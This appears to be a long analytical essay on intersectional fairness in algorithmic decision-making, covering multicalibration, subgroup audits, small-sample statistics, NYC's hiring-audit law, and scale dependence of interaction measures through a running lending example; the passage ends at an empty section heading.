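*Multicalibration* is about the accuracy of predictions and not the sharing out of approvals. A score is calibrated if, among the people to whom the lender gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% repay. Multicalibration requires this within every group on the list:

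|P(repays | score = v, group g) − v| ≤ α

for every score v, where α (alpha) is the tolerated error. Suppose the lender gives all women a score of 80%, but 90% of white women repay and 70% of Black women do, in equal numbers. The score is calibrated for women and wrong for both subgroups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complicated than the rules that pick the groups out. The "computationally identifiable" groups of the title are those that an efficient program can pick out from the data.

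A multicalibrated lender can still approve half as many Black women as white men if its records show that fewer of them repay. Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration the weaker criterion because it allows this, and they attribute many such differences in risk to unfair social conditions. They accept it where the harm is the wrong prediction itself, as in Gender Shades. Choosing between the criteria therefore depends partly on what the lender owes people, which testing every combination of attributes does not settle.

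### Searching millions of subgroups

An auditor can check every subgroup by hand when there are two attributes, but not when there are a dozen. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to the standard machine learning problem of predicting the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. Intuitively, any pattern of attributes that predicts refusal identifies a group that the lender refuses unusually often. No efficient method is likely to solve this problem in every case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it in practice. The training procedure that Kearns and colleagues propose is a game in which a "learner" proposes a decision rule, an "auditor" looks for the subgroup that the rule treats worst, and the learner revises the rule.

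Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace the auditor's guesswork with an exact search. If the search finishes, it can prove that no subgroup is treated worse than the one it found. Their program trains a classifier, looks for a subgroup that breaks the fairness limit, adds a constraint for that subgroup, and trains again. On five US census datasets, with up to 56 million subgroups, it never needed more than 47 constraints. Accuracy usually fell only modestly. On new data, the weighted gaps rose slightly above the limit but mostly stayed within 1.5 times the limit. The program also found larger gaps than the earlier method did, which suggests that method can certify an unfair classifier as fair.

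The search largely solves the computational problem, but it doesn't add information about small groups. The dataset with 56 million subgroups covers 138,554 people and 12 attributes. Each person can belong to at most 4,095 subgroups, so the average subgroup has no more than about ten members. Because Němeček and colleagues weight their measures by group size, most of these subgroups are too small to exceed the limit, however badly the classifier treats them.

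Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use a single number for the whole table, the *mutual information* between the protected attributes A and some benefit B, such as approval:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The sum runs over every combination of attributes a and every outcome b. It is zero exactly when people's attributes do not help predict their outcomes. In the gerrymandering example, approval shares no information with gender alone or race alone, but it shares one bit with the pair, the most that a yes-or-no decision allows. Monnier and colleagues can express other criteria by changing B. Restricting the calculation to people who repaid, for instance, compares their approval rates across subgroups. They add the sum to the quantity minimised during training. Because the sum is an average over people, small groups again have little effect on it.

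*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses the risk of correcting differences that are only noise. Its measure, the *significant excess*, counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 5 to 35 points, the measure counts 5 points, and if the interval includes zero, it counts nothing. One test used 228 subgroups with an average of about 20 people each. On a German credit dataset where almost no gap was statistically detectable, the full method left the model's predictions about as good as before. Without the significance threshold, strong fairness penalties raised the model's prediction error to about what it would have been if the model had given everyone a 50% chance. The researchers acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, in which case the method does nothing to reduce it.

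### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must hire an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group.

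If the lender's approval rates were an employer's selection rates, the ratio would be 0.76 for women compared with men and 0.70 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. In the table that crosses race and gender, the ratio for Black women would be 0.50. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio but sets no minimum for it.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report its size and selection rate. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, the rule affects groups of fewer than 20 people, whose ratios would mean little. But in a pool of 100,000, it can hide a minority of 1,900 people that an auditor could measure reliably. The city set the cut-off as a share of the data, although the reliability of an estimate depends on the number of people.

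Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The law requires the crossed table, but Němeček and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of audits under the law, write that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

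### What 20 people can reveal

Every added attribute divides the data further. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, points out that thirty attributes with two values each give 2^30 subgroups, or more than a billion. If everyone in the world applied for a loan, the average subgroup would have about eight members. More realistic lists also produce many subgroups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592, even without age, for a European audit with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

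Suppose the lender's records contain only 20 Black women, of whom it approved 8, or 40%. A standard approximation, which Himmelreich and colleagues use, gives a range for the true rate:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

Here m is the observed rate and n is the number of people. The result is 40% plus or minus 18 points, or 22% to 58%. This range is a 90% confidence interval, which means the procedure that produced it captures the true rate about nine times in ten. The whole range is well below white men's 80%, so even a sample of 20 people can be enough to detect a large disparity. But it includes 55%, the rate that the additive model predicts, so these records can't show whether the combined penalty is equal to the sum of the two separate penalties or larger.

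The problem grows with the number of groups. If an auditor computes such intervals for 228 subgroups, about 23 will miss the true rate by chance alone, and those are most likely to attract attention.

Collecting more data sometimes solves the problem. If Buolamwini and Gebru had used the 22 darker-skinned women in the government benchmark and found the same Microsoft error rate of about 21%, the uncertainty interval would have run from 7% to 35%. With the 270 or so in their own collection, it runs from 17% to 25%. Researchers can find enough people for four subgroups, but they are much less likely to do so for 2,592.

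Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements that any measure should meet despite the shortage of data:

- *Minimal justice*: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
- *Consistent conceptualisation*: the formula must apply its own idea of fairness to everyone. A measure that claims to require equality but tolerates severe discrimination against a small enough share of people fails this.
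- *Incentive compatibility*: nobody should be able to improve the score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

Weighting by group size fails at least the first, and probably the last. Suppose a company's model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for some minority. If the minority is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the company doubles the minority's share by collecting more data, the gap rises to about 0.014. With a limit of 0.01, the company goes from passing to failing without treating anybody worse.

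Their own proposal replaces equality with *sufficiency*, meaning that the model must work well enough for every group, but not equally well. They offer two versions, which differ in where the burden of proof lies. The optimist presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and uses the upper end of each group's interval. The pessimist presumes the reverse and uses the lower end. If a model is right for 14 of the 20 people in its worst-served group, or 70%, the optimist would certify it for any required accuracy up to 87%, and the pessimist only up to 53%. With 1,000 people in that group and the same 70% accuracy, the limits would be 72% and 68%.

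The pessimist's version seems better suited to lending, because a company can raise its score by gathering more data on a neglected group. The optimist's version could reward a company for not gathering that data, although in tests on standard datasets both scores tended to rise as the data grew.

Neither version is ready for use. The approximate interval fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the model is right for all 20 people, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, though an exact calculation would allow a true rate as low as 86%. A group of one person, correctly classified, would get a perfect score even on the pessimistic measure. Himmelreich and colleagues present their measures as illustrations, and better intervals would fix this fault. The move to sufficiency is a more serious problem. If 70% is good enough, a model that is right for 71% of Black women and 99% of white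 men passes, and many people who worry about discrimination would object to that gap.

### Borrowing from larger groups

Auditors can also cope with small groups by *pooling* information, which means using what they know about larger or similar groups to inform the estimate for a small one. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) show why this might be necessary in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*. In a well-known census dataset, the smaller of the two gender groups has 9,216 people. Crossing gender with nationality reduces the smallest subgroup to 963, and adding race reduces it to 5.

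Their most interesting model starts from addition and departs from it where the data justify doing so. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of a group's approvals divided by its refusals:

log-odds for subgroup s ~ Normal(c + the sum of the effects of its attributes, σ)

The middle of this bell curve is the additive prediction, and σ (sigma) is how far subgroups typically differ from it. The model estimates σ from all the subgroups together. For the lender, adding on the log-odds scale predicts an approval rate of 52% for Black women. If the lender approved 8 of the 20 Black women in its records, or 40%, the pooled estimate will lie between 40% and 52%. With thousands of Black women in the records, the estimate would be very close to the observed rate.

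With the full census data, the pooled model predicted unseen outcomes only slightly better than the raw subgroup rates did, but its advantage was clearer with a tenth of the data. A purely additive model did about as well as the pooled one, which is some evidence that adding up the effects of each attribute was a decent approximation in that dataset, at least on this scale.

Pooling is meant to protect small intersectional subgroups, but it assumes that the effects of their separate attributes add up unless there is strong evidence that they don't, so it tends to hide a harm distinctive to one small group. The defence is that the raw rate for five people is hardly better, and that the model can use larger subgroups to estimate how much departure from that assumption to expect. This defence is reasonable when the auditor reports the uncertainty and the raw counts along with the pooled estimate,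 but much weaker when the auditor reports only the pooled estimate.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, suggest more selective borrowing, such as using patterns among Black men to learn about Black women, but only where there is reason to think the two groups share them. They are wary of using synthetic data to make up for missing people, since generating artificial faces of an under-represented group can have ugly historical parallels. They also warn that the largest gap between two subgroups, a common summary, can hide a persistent ranking of the subgroups. In their experiments on census data, the groups with the highest rates of good outcomes in the original data also tended to get the most favourable treatment from the model, even when the researchers had trained it to be fair.

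### When to stop splitting

Even with better statistics, the auditor still has to decide which attributes to cross. Kong argues that the whole approach faces a dilemma. If it requires parity among all possible subgroups, the auditor has to keep splitting groups until each contains one person, and the test no longer has anything particular to do with racism or sexism. If the auditor stops earlier, they have to choose which subgroups count, and she thinks the choice will be arbitrary. An audit that crosses race and gender but ignores disability repeats the mistake of an audit that considered race but ignored gender.

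Researchers often test only groups large enough to measure. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression it suffers. She also describes a case in which the group isn't in the data at all. Airport body scanners make the operator choose "male" or "female", and either choice can lead the machine to flag the body of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary writer, as suspicious. Nobody can compare false-alarm rates for nonbinary travellers if the system has no category for them.

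The problem of endless splitting is less serious than it looks, because an auditor who can search for the worst-treated subgroup doesn't have to list a billion of them, and can report the depth at which the data run out. The other half of the dilemma, arbitrary choice, is a stronger objection, but it proves less than Kong suggests. Group size helps determine which groups an auditor can measure, but it's a mistake to use it to decide which ones deserve protection. There can be better reasons for choosing a group. A record of exclusion from credit, for example, is a reason to test outcomes for Black women that doesn't apply to left-handed graduates of West Coast universities. People will disagree about such reasons, and Kong is right that the disagreement is political, but that doesn't make every choice arbitrary.

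The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, think the regress is a problem for intersectionality as well as for fairness tests. They trace it to reading intersectionality as a general theory in which every social category shapes every other. If "women" is too crude a group because race matters, then "Black women" is too crude because class matters, and so on. The splitting doesn't stop even at individuals, since one woman's situation changes as she ages, moves, or loses her job.

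Gasdaglis and Madva show how the theory that each combination of attributes brings its own form of discrimination could backfire in court. Suppose twelve Asian American women sue over racialised sexual harassment. The employer could answer that some are of Vietnamese and others of Chinese descent, that some are middle-class and others working-class, and that by the plaintiffs' own theory no two of them have suffered the same discrimination. Gasdaglis and Madva worry that the theory, taken literally, would leave no groups, whereas the judge in the General Motors case feared that recognising combinations would create too many protected groups.

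Their solution borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of a *regulative* principle, which guides inquiry without describing its results. For example, a scientist should look for a single force behind electricity and magnetism, and for different species within the dog family, without assuming that either search will succeed. They propose that researchers and activists use intersectionality in the same way, treating existing categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing" in order to expose and resist injustice. This means continuing to look for differences within groups and for what different groups share, and investigating whether a particular division matters.

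On this reading, an auditor can stop at race and gender without contradicting intersectionality, as long as she treats that choice as provisional. If her table of results by race and gender shows a gap for Black women, she might next ask whether the gap is concentrated among immigrants or single mothers. If it shows no gap, she might ask whether the lender treats Black women differently in a way the table doesn't measure.

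The drawback is that the principle gives no standard for when an audit is good enough. That is acceptable in research, where someone can always do another study, but a company facing a legal deadline needs a list of groups. The company can use a list and still follow the principle if whoever writes it also states what evidence would justify adding a group and sets a date to review it.

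## Keeping the variables and measuring interaction

An audit that crosses race and gender shows that the lender approves 40% of Black women. It doesn't show how that figure relates to the other three approval rates, so it doesn't establish whether Black women's disadvantage is the sum of a race penalty and a gender penalty. Some researchers try to answer that question with the same table. They keep race and gender as separate columns and treat intersectionality as a testable claim about how their effects combine.

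### Intersectionality as a causal claim

Social scientists have complained that it is hard to draw testable predictions from writing on intersectionality. In *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) respond by using causal graphs to restate some of the theory's characteristic claims.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the one directly affects the other. For the lender, arrows might run from race and gender to income, and from income to approval. If loan officers also react to race and gender themselves, two more arrows run straight from those variables to approval. An arrow from gender to approval means that changing an applicant's gender, and nothing else in the graph, would change the chance of approval for at least some people. In practice, researchers can only change what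 the lender perceives, for example by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's. (Some critics doubt that race and gender can be causes at all. Bright and his co-authors defend the idea, but it depends on assumptions that the relational view of race and gender calls into question.)

One kind of claim they translate is that effects are *non-additive*. If the gaps between the lender's four groups are entirely causal, the penalty for being a Black woman is 15 points larger than the separate penalties for being Black and for being a woman combined.

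*The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* measures departures of this kind in social security coverage, using census records of 10.7 million people aged 15 or over. It compares groups and doesn't establish causes. Adding the separate penalties for being Indigenous, being female and having a disability predicts that 18.2% of Indigenous women with disabilities lack coverage, but 19.8% do. With so many people, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A larger departure also doesn't mean that a group is worse off. Indigenous men with disabilities exceeded their prediction by only 0.6 points, yet 22.1% of them lacked coverage. Little of the women's 1.6-point excess depends on having all three attributes. The combination of disability and being female accounts for 0.9 points, and the combination of disability and Indigenous identity for 0.6, which leaves about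 0.1 for everything else.

The other kind of claim is about a *switch*, a causal connection that exists only for people at an intersection. Suppose the lender treats a gap in employment as a warning sign in applications from Black women but not in anyone else's. An auditor could test this by comparing applicants with and without gaps in each of the four groups. If the lender approves 20% of Black women with a gap and 60% of those without, and gaps make no difference to anyone else, the claim is right. It would be wrong if a gap lowered white women's approval rate just as much.

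Both translations help to answer the charge that quantitative research is inherently additive. A causal graph specifies which variables affect approval, but not how their effects combine:

approval = f(gender, race, income, other influences)

The function f can take any form, additive or not, so a researcher who suspects a switch can choose a function that contains one. The charge applies to researchers who use the additive model without checking it, but not to causal modelling in general.

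The same flexibility means that an ordinary causal graph can't show whether an interaction exists. The graph for a lender that approves 55% of Black women is identical to the graph for one that approves 40%. *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* (Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues, 2021) proposes a separate kind of diagram for interactions, which distinguishes direct ones from indirect and confounded ones.

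The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Suppose the lender has two branches. Women's approval rate is 10 points below men's at the northern branch and 30 points below at the southern one, and the officers at each branch treat women of every race alike. All the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants use the northern branch, and the other Black applicants use the southern one. If both branches approve 65% of Black men, the northern branch approves 55% of Black women and the southern branch 35%, for an overall rate of 40%. The gender gap is then 25 points among Black applicants and 10 among white applicants, so the interaction is again −15 points, even though no officer penalises women more for being Black. The interaction is indirect because race affects the gender penalty only through which branch applicants use, and the remedy is to deal with sexism at the southern branch.

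Some researchers reject interaction as a test of intersectionality. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes intersectionality as a framework for understanding differences and social power, which a missing interaction can't falsify. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* warns that "interaction" means something different in regression than in intersectionality theory, where it concerns interlocking, inseparable systems of oppression. Both points are compatible with the causal reading, since Bright, Malinsky and Thompson translate only some of the literature's claims into causal terms. Finding that the two penalties add up at one bank would refute the claim that they interact there, but not the framework. But if a missing interaction is no evidence against the framework, a large one is not much evidence for it.

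### What the subgroup measures detect

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) classifies most AI research on intersectional subgroups as additive. That isn't quite right, because comparing subgroups' approval rates doesn't assume that penalties add up or test whether they do. The work's alternative is to change one bias in an image generator and check whether other biases change too. For example, one could balance the genders in pictures of doctors and see whether the racial mix shifts. This would usefully show how correcting one bias affects another, but not how two penalties combine in one person's treatment.

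Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether the usual measures detect interaction. They first used three quantities to define four types of discrimination. The average effect of gender is women's approval rate minus men's, across all races. The average effect of race is Black applicants' approval rate minus white applicants', across both genders. The interaction is how far, in percentage points, the combined effect of race and gender departs from the sum of their separate effects.

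They then simulated five sets of loan decisions, each with 10,000 applicants. One set had no bias, and each of the others represented one type of discrimination. The simulation assigns gender and race at random, with even odds, and then generates education, income, savings, loan amount and loan length. It approves applicants whose resulting score passes a threshold. Three coefficients control the bias in the final decision: one for gender, one for race, and one for their product, which affects only Black women.

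| Type | Average effects of gender and race | Interaction | Coefficients (gender, race, product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | both zero | zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single-axis | only one is non-zero | zero | 2.00, 0, 0 |
| Multiple | both non-zero | zero | 0.85, 0.90, 0 |
| Intersectional | both zero | non-zero | 0, 0, 2.00 |
| Compounded | both non-zero | non-zero | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 |

Four measures can be applied directly to the decisions:

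- *Demographic disparity* is 1 minus the lowest subgroup approval rate divided by the highest.
- *Slift* is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' approval rates.
- *Elift* is similar, but compares each subgroup with the overall approval rate.
- *Subgroup unfairness* is the size-weighted gap that Kearns and colleagues proposed.

Scores were lowest for the single-axis data, then rose through the intersectional, multiple and compounded data. In further simulations, they rose steadily as Kanubala and Valera strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction. Kanubala and Valera then trained a simple classifier, which was about 94% accurate, on three-quarters of each dataset and applied eight measures to its predictions for the rest. The measures again gave high scores where the bias was additive, and a few also showed disparities in the predictions from the unbiased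 data.

Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures can't distinguish additive from intersectional discrimination, and that they respond more strongly to the additive kind. The first conclusion is correct, and simple arithmetic is enough to prove it. Here are three lenders, each with equal numbers of applicants in the four groups:

| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80% | 80% | 100% |
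| White women | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Black men | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Black women | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Interaction | 0 points | −40 points | 0 points |
| Demographic disparity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Slift | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Elift | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Subgroup unfairness | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Demographic disparity and slift depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so they are the same for lenders A and B. The interaction also depends on the two middle rates. If white men's rate is 80% and Black women's is 40%, the other two rates can lie anywhere in between, and the interaction can be anything from −40 to +40 points. Elift and subgroup unfairness depend on the middle rates through the overall average, and they are higher for lender B than for lender A. But they are the same for lenders B and C, although C's penalties simply add up.

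The experiment doesn't support the claim that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias. Lenders A and B are a counterexample to it as a general rule, since no measure in the table is higher for A. The ranking in the simulation depends on how much bias the researchers put into each dataset. The compounded data ranked highest, but the coefficients for Black women there total 3.08, compared with 2.00 in the intersectional data and 1.75 in the multiple data.

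White men face no coefficient in either dataset, so with those totals a measure based on extremes should give a higher score to the intersectional data (total 2.00) than to the multiple data (total 1.75). Kanubala and Valera found the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the simulation also allows bias in education, income and loan terms, and the paper's lists of settings omit how strong that bias is. Chance may also have contributed, because they drew each dataset only once. A fairer comparison would give Black women the same approval rate in both datasets, as with lenders A and B.

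They also report that all four measures stayed near zero when there was no bias. But they had rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. The dataset with the lowest score would therefore have scored 0 however large its raw score was.

A deeper problem is that the definition of intersectional discrimination requires the average effects of race and gender to be zero. Lender B penalises only Black women, but this lowers the average for all women to 60%, against 80% for men, and also lowers the average for Black applicants. By these definitions, lender B's discrimination is compounded rather than intersectional. The same is true of the discrimination in the simulated "intersectional" data, because a zero coefficient for gender doesn't produce a zero average effect of gender.

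With four groups of equal size, both average effects can be zero only if Black women have the same approval rate as white men, and white women the same rate as Black men. A lender that harms only Black women therefore cannot meet the definition, but one that favours Black women and white men equally over everybody else can. A better definition would compare each group with white men, requiring that gender make no difference among white applicants and that race make no difference among men. This definition describes a switch, and Lender B meets it.

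The subgroup measures can still detect large gaps, but the difference between lenders A and B matters when someone has to find the cause. Equalising the approval rates of white men and white women would mean changing some of lender A's decisions but none of lender B's. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate direct, indirect and interaction effects. A simpler first step is to publish all four rates, from which anyone can calculate the interaction.

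### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Anyone who calculates an interaction has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the answer. This *scale dependence* affects the best-known figures in the field. Take IBM's error rates in the audit by Buolamwini and Gebru: 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The last figure is either more or less than the other three would predict, depending on the scale:

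| Scale | Calculation | Predicted error rate for darker women | Actual rate (34.7%) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.0 + 7.1 − 0.3 | 18.8% | higher |
| Ratios of error rates | 12.0 × 7.1 / 0.3 | 284% | lower |
| Odds of an error | 0.136 × 0.076 / 0.0030 = 3.46 | 78% | lower |
| Ratios of accuracy rates | 88.0 × 92.9 / 99.7 = 82.0 | 18.0% | higher |

The program's error rate for darker-skinned men is 40 times its rate for lighter-skinned men, and its rate for lighter-skinned women is about 24 times as high. Multiplying these ratios predicts that the rate for darker-skinned women will be 947 times the rate for lighter-skinned men, or 284%. The actual rate is 116 times as high. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, the program could not have done worse than predicted on this scale even if it had got every darker-skinned woman wrong.

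This happens because the baseline is tiny, since 0.3% of about 385 lighter-skinned men is roughly one photograph. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on that photograph. IBM's program would have had to misclassify about eight lighter-skinned men to reverse the result in odds, and about ten to reverse it in ratios. For Microsoft's program, which made no errors on lighter-skinned men, the ratios are undefined because they require dividing by zero.

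Disagreement between scales is normal. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, measure interaction in points and in ratios like this:

I(points) = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

I(ratios) = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

Here p₁₁ is the rate for people with both attributes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates for people with one, and p₀₀ the rate for people with neither. Effects add up if the first quantity is 0, and they multiply if the second is 1. The two measures conflict for smoking and asbestos, as they do for IBM's errors. Lung cancer occurred in 0.11% of people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the effects gives about 1.5% for people with both exposures, and multiplying them gives about 5.8%.

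A little algebra shows why the two scales can't both come out clean. The multiplicative prediction minus the additive one is

(p₁₀ − p₀₀) × (p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀

This is zero only if at least one of the attributes has no effect on its own. If race and gender both affect the outcome, their effects cannot be both exactly additive and exactly multiplicative. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on *some* scale is relatively uninteresting, because it shows only that both factors have an effect.

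Scale dependence also affects the simulated loan data. Kanubala and Valera define interaction in percentage points, but their coefficients add up inside a score, before a threshold turns the score into a decision. A zero coefficient for the product therefore doesn't guarantee a zero interaction in points. If a lender approves 80% of white men, subtracting the coefficients from their "multiple" dataset, 0.85 and 0.90, from the log-odds gives approval rates of 63% for white women, 62% for Black men and 41% for Black women. Adding the gaps in points predicts 45% for Black women, so the model has an interaction of −4 points even though it was designed to have none.

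A researcher should therefore have a reason for choosing a scale. Percentage points are the right choice for deciding where a remedy would help the most people, because they measure how many people in every 100 are affected. In the IBM results, darker skin multiplies men's error rate by 40 and women's by about 5, so it seems to matter more for men, and a company that relied on ratios would start with them. But if IBM made its program as accurate on darker skin as on lighter skin, it would correct about 28 errors for every 100 darker-skinned women and 12 for every 100 darker-skinned men, so the company should start with the women.

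Measuring interaction in percentage points also gives a minimum for the share of Black women whom the lender refuses only because they are both Black and women. This requires two strong assumptions: that the four groups are otherwise comparable, and that being Black or being a woman never helps anyone get a loan. For the original lender, the interaction in refusals is 60 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 15 points. Under these assumptions, at least 15% of Black women applicants were refused but would have got the loan if the lender had seen them as white women, and also if it had seen them as Black men. Such refusals are close to what many people mean by discrimination against someone as a Black woman.

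Even so, no single step in the process has to respond to the combination. Independent rules can produce fewer refusals than addition predicts, as with the lender's earnings and neighbourhood rules, but they can also produce more. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a disease that develops in two independent stages. Lending can work the same way. Suppose the lender refuses an application only when both a credit model and a human reviewer reject it. The model rejects 40% of men and 60% of women, whatever their race. The reviewer rejects 50% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants, whatever their gender. If the two decisions are independent, the lender refuses 20% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 45% of Black women. Addition predicts 40% for Black women, so there is an interaction of five percentage points on the additive scale, but none on the ratio scale.

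VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction in both points and ratios, but researchers seldom do. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that they cite, 61% assessed interaction or something close to it, but only one study reported a measure in points. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, since standard logistic regression software reports interactions in odds.

### Reversals that no scale removes

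Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In King's income figures for 1979 graduates, for example, Black men had a lower median income than white men, but Black women had a higher median income than white women.

No change of scale that keeps larger numbers larger, such as taking logarithms or square roots, can make these figures fit the additive model. On any such scale, Black men's figure stays below white men's and Black women's stays above white women's. The race difference is therefore negative for men and positive for women, but the model requires it to be the same for both.

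Without a reversal, the departure from additivity is less secure, because a defender of the additive model could always find some scale on which it works. At the original lender, women do worse within each race and Black applicants do worse within each gender. These effects add up exactly on a scale where the step from 70% to 80% counts as 25 units and each percentage point outside that range counts as one. White women (70%) are then 25 units below white men (80%), and Black women (40%) are 25 units below Black men (65%). However, nobody would have another reason to use that scale, and the interaction is negative whether measured in percentage points, ratios or odds.

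Geneticists have the same problem when they study whether a gene's effect depends on a person's environment. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait creates interactions, which a large enough study will detect. Rescaling does not remove an interaction in which the gene's effect is positive in one environment and negative in another.

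A switch, where one factor has an effect only when another is present, also holds on every scale, because two equal numbers stay equal when the scale changes. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer risk only in smokers. So of the two claims that Bright and colleagues translate, the switch depends less on the choice of scale than non-additivity in general does.

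The Face++ results in Gender Shades come close to a switch, in which skin colour affects the error rate for only one gender. Among men, the error rate was almost the same for lighter skin (0.8%) and darker skin (0.7%), but among women it rose from 6.0% to 34.5%. The pattern holds whether the differences are measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. Strictly, the slightly lower rate for darker-skinned men would make this a reversal, but that difference amounts to about one photograph.

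In the South African sample, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru singled out that country because its parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members and its photographs were good and consistent, so poor images couldn't easily explain the gap. But the sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A program that misclassifies one in ten lighter-skinned women would still have roughly a 6% chance of making no mistakes on a group that small. Across all six countries, Microsoft's program also misclassified 6.0% of darker-skinned men.

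Small samples can also produce false reversals. The test that VanderWeele and Knol describe calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each group, and accepts a reversal only if one interval lies wholly above zero and the other wholly below it. Taking the logarithm of each person's income before averaging can change which group has the higher average. Three people who earn $10,000, $10,000 and $100,000 have a higher average income than three who each earn $30,000, but a lower average log income. According to the genetics paper, outliers can also make a reversal depend on the scale. King's figures avoid the problem with averages because they are medians, and the person in the middle stays in the middle on any order-preserving scale.

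### Four parameters for four groups

Critics sometimes treat any departure from addition as evidence against using race and gender as variables. That doesn't follow, because a model can keep both variables and add a term for their product:

Y = a + bG + cR + dGR

As before, G is 1 for women and R is 1 for Black applicants, so GR is 1 only for Black women. For the lender, a is 80, b is −10, c is −15 and d, the interaction, is also −15. The model gives 80 − 10 − 15 − 15 = 40% for Black women, which is their actual rate.

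The model would have fit any other figure exactly too, because it has four parameters for four groups and can match any four approval rates. Statisticians call such a model *saturated*. It can reproduce even the lender that approves only Black men and white women, with a = 0, b = 100, c = 100 and d = −200. VanderWeele and Knol give versions for ratios and odds, which also fit any four rates as long as none is 0% or 100%. Reversals and switches refute the additive model on every scale, but they don't refute the use of two variables, because a model with an interaction term fits them as well.

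Defenders of the variables can't claim the perfect fit as a success, however, because a model that fits every possible result passes no test. A researcher could also drop race and gender altogether and use one variable with four values, one for each group:

Y = 80 for white men, 70 for white women, 65 for Black men, 40 for Black women

Someone who thinks "Black woman" is a single identity with no separable parts could use this model. It predicts exactly the same four approval rates as the saturated model, so we can't use those rates to choose between the two.

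The saturated model becomes hard to use as the number of attributes grows. Twelve attributes with two values each need 4,096 parameters, and many of the groups will contain few people or none. Researchers then have to assume that most higher-order interactions are small. Data can provide evidence against this assumption, but if it fails, that shows that the model needs more interaction terms, not that race and gender were the wrong variables.

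To show that race and gender are not separate variables, a critic therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on the pattern of group averages. The critic could argue that a 1 in the gender column means something different for a Black applicant than for a white applicant. If so, b in the saturated model is still the gap between white women and white men, but a researcher has no grounds for calling it the effect of gender.

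## Race and gender as social relations

On the *relational view*, to belong to a race or gender is to stand in certain social relations, not to have a trait. Being a tenant is also relational. It depends on a landlord, a lease and laws, so nobody could discover it by examining the tenant's body. The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines race in this way, as Bernstein explains in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*. On her definition, a group is racialised in some setting if its members hold a subordinate or privileged position there and people single them out for it by real or imagined bodily features, taken as signs of ancestry in a particular part of the world. Skin colour can then mark a person's race without being what race consists in.

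A dataset can record a relation as a variable. Lenders record whether an applicant is a tenant, for example, and nobody thinks this misdescribes tenancy. Those who hold the relational view therefore need a further reason to object to representing gender and race as the variables G and R. They have argued that a race column hides the institutions behind racial inequality, and that causal models represent race and gender as separable from things that partly constitute them.

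### What a race column leaves out

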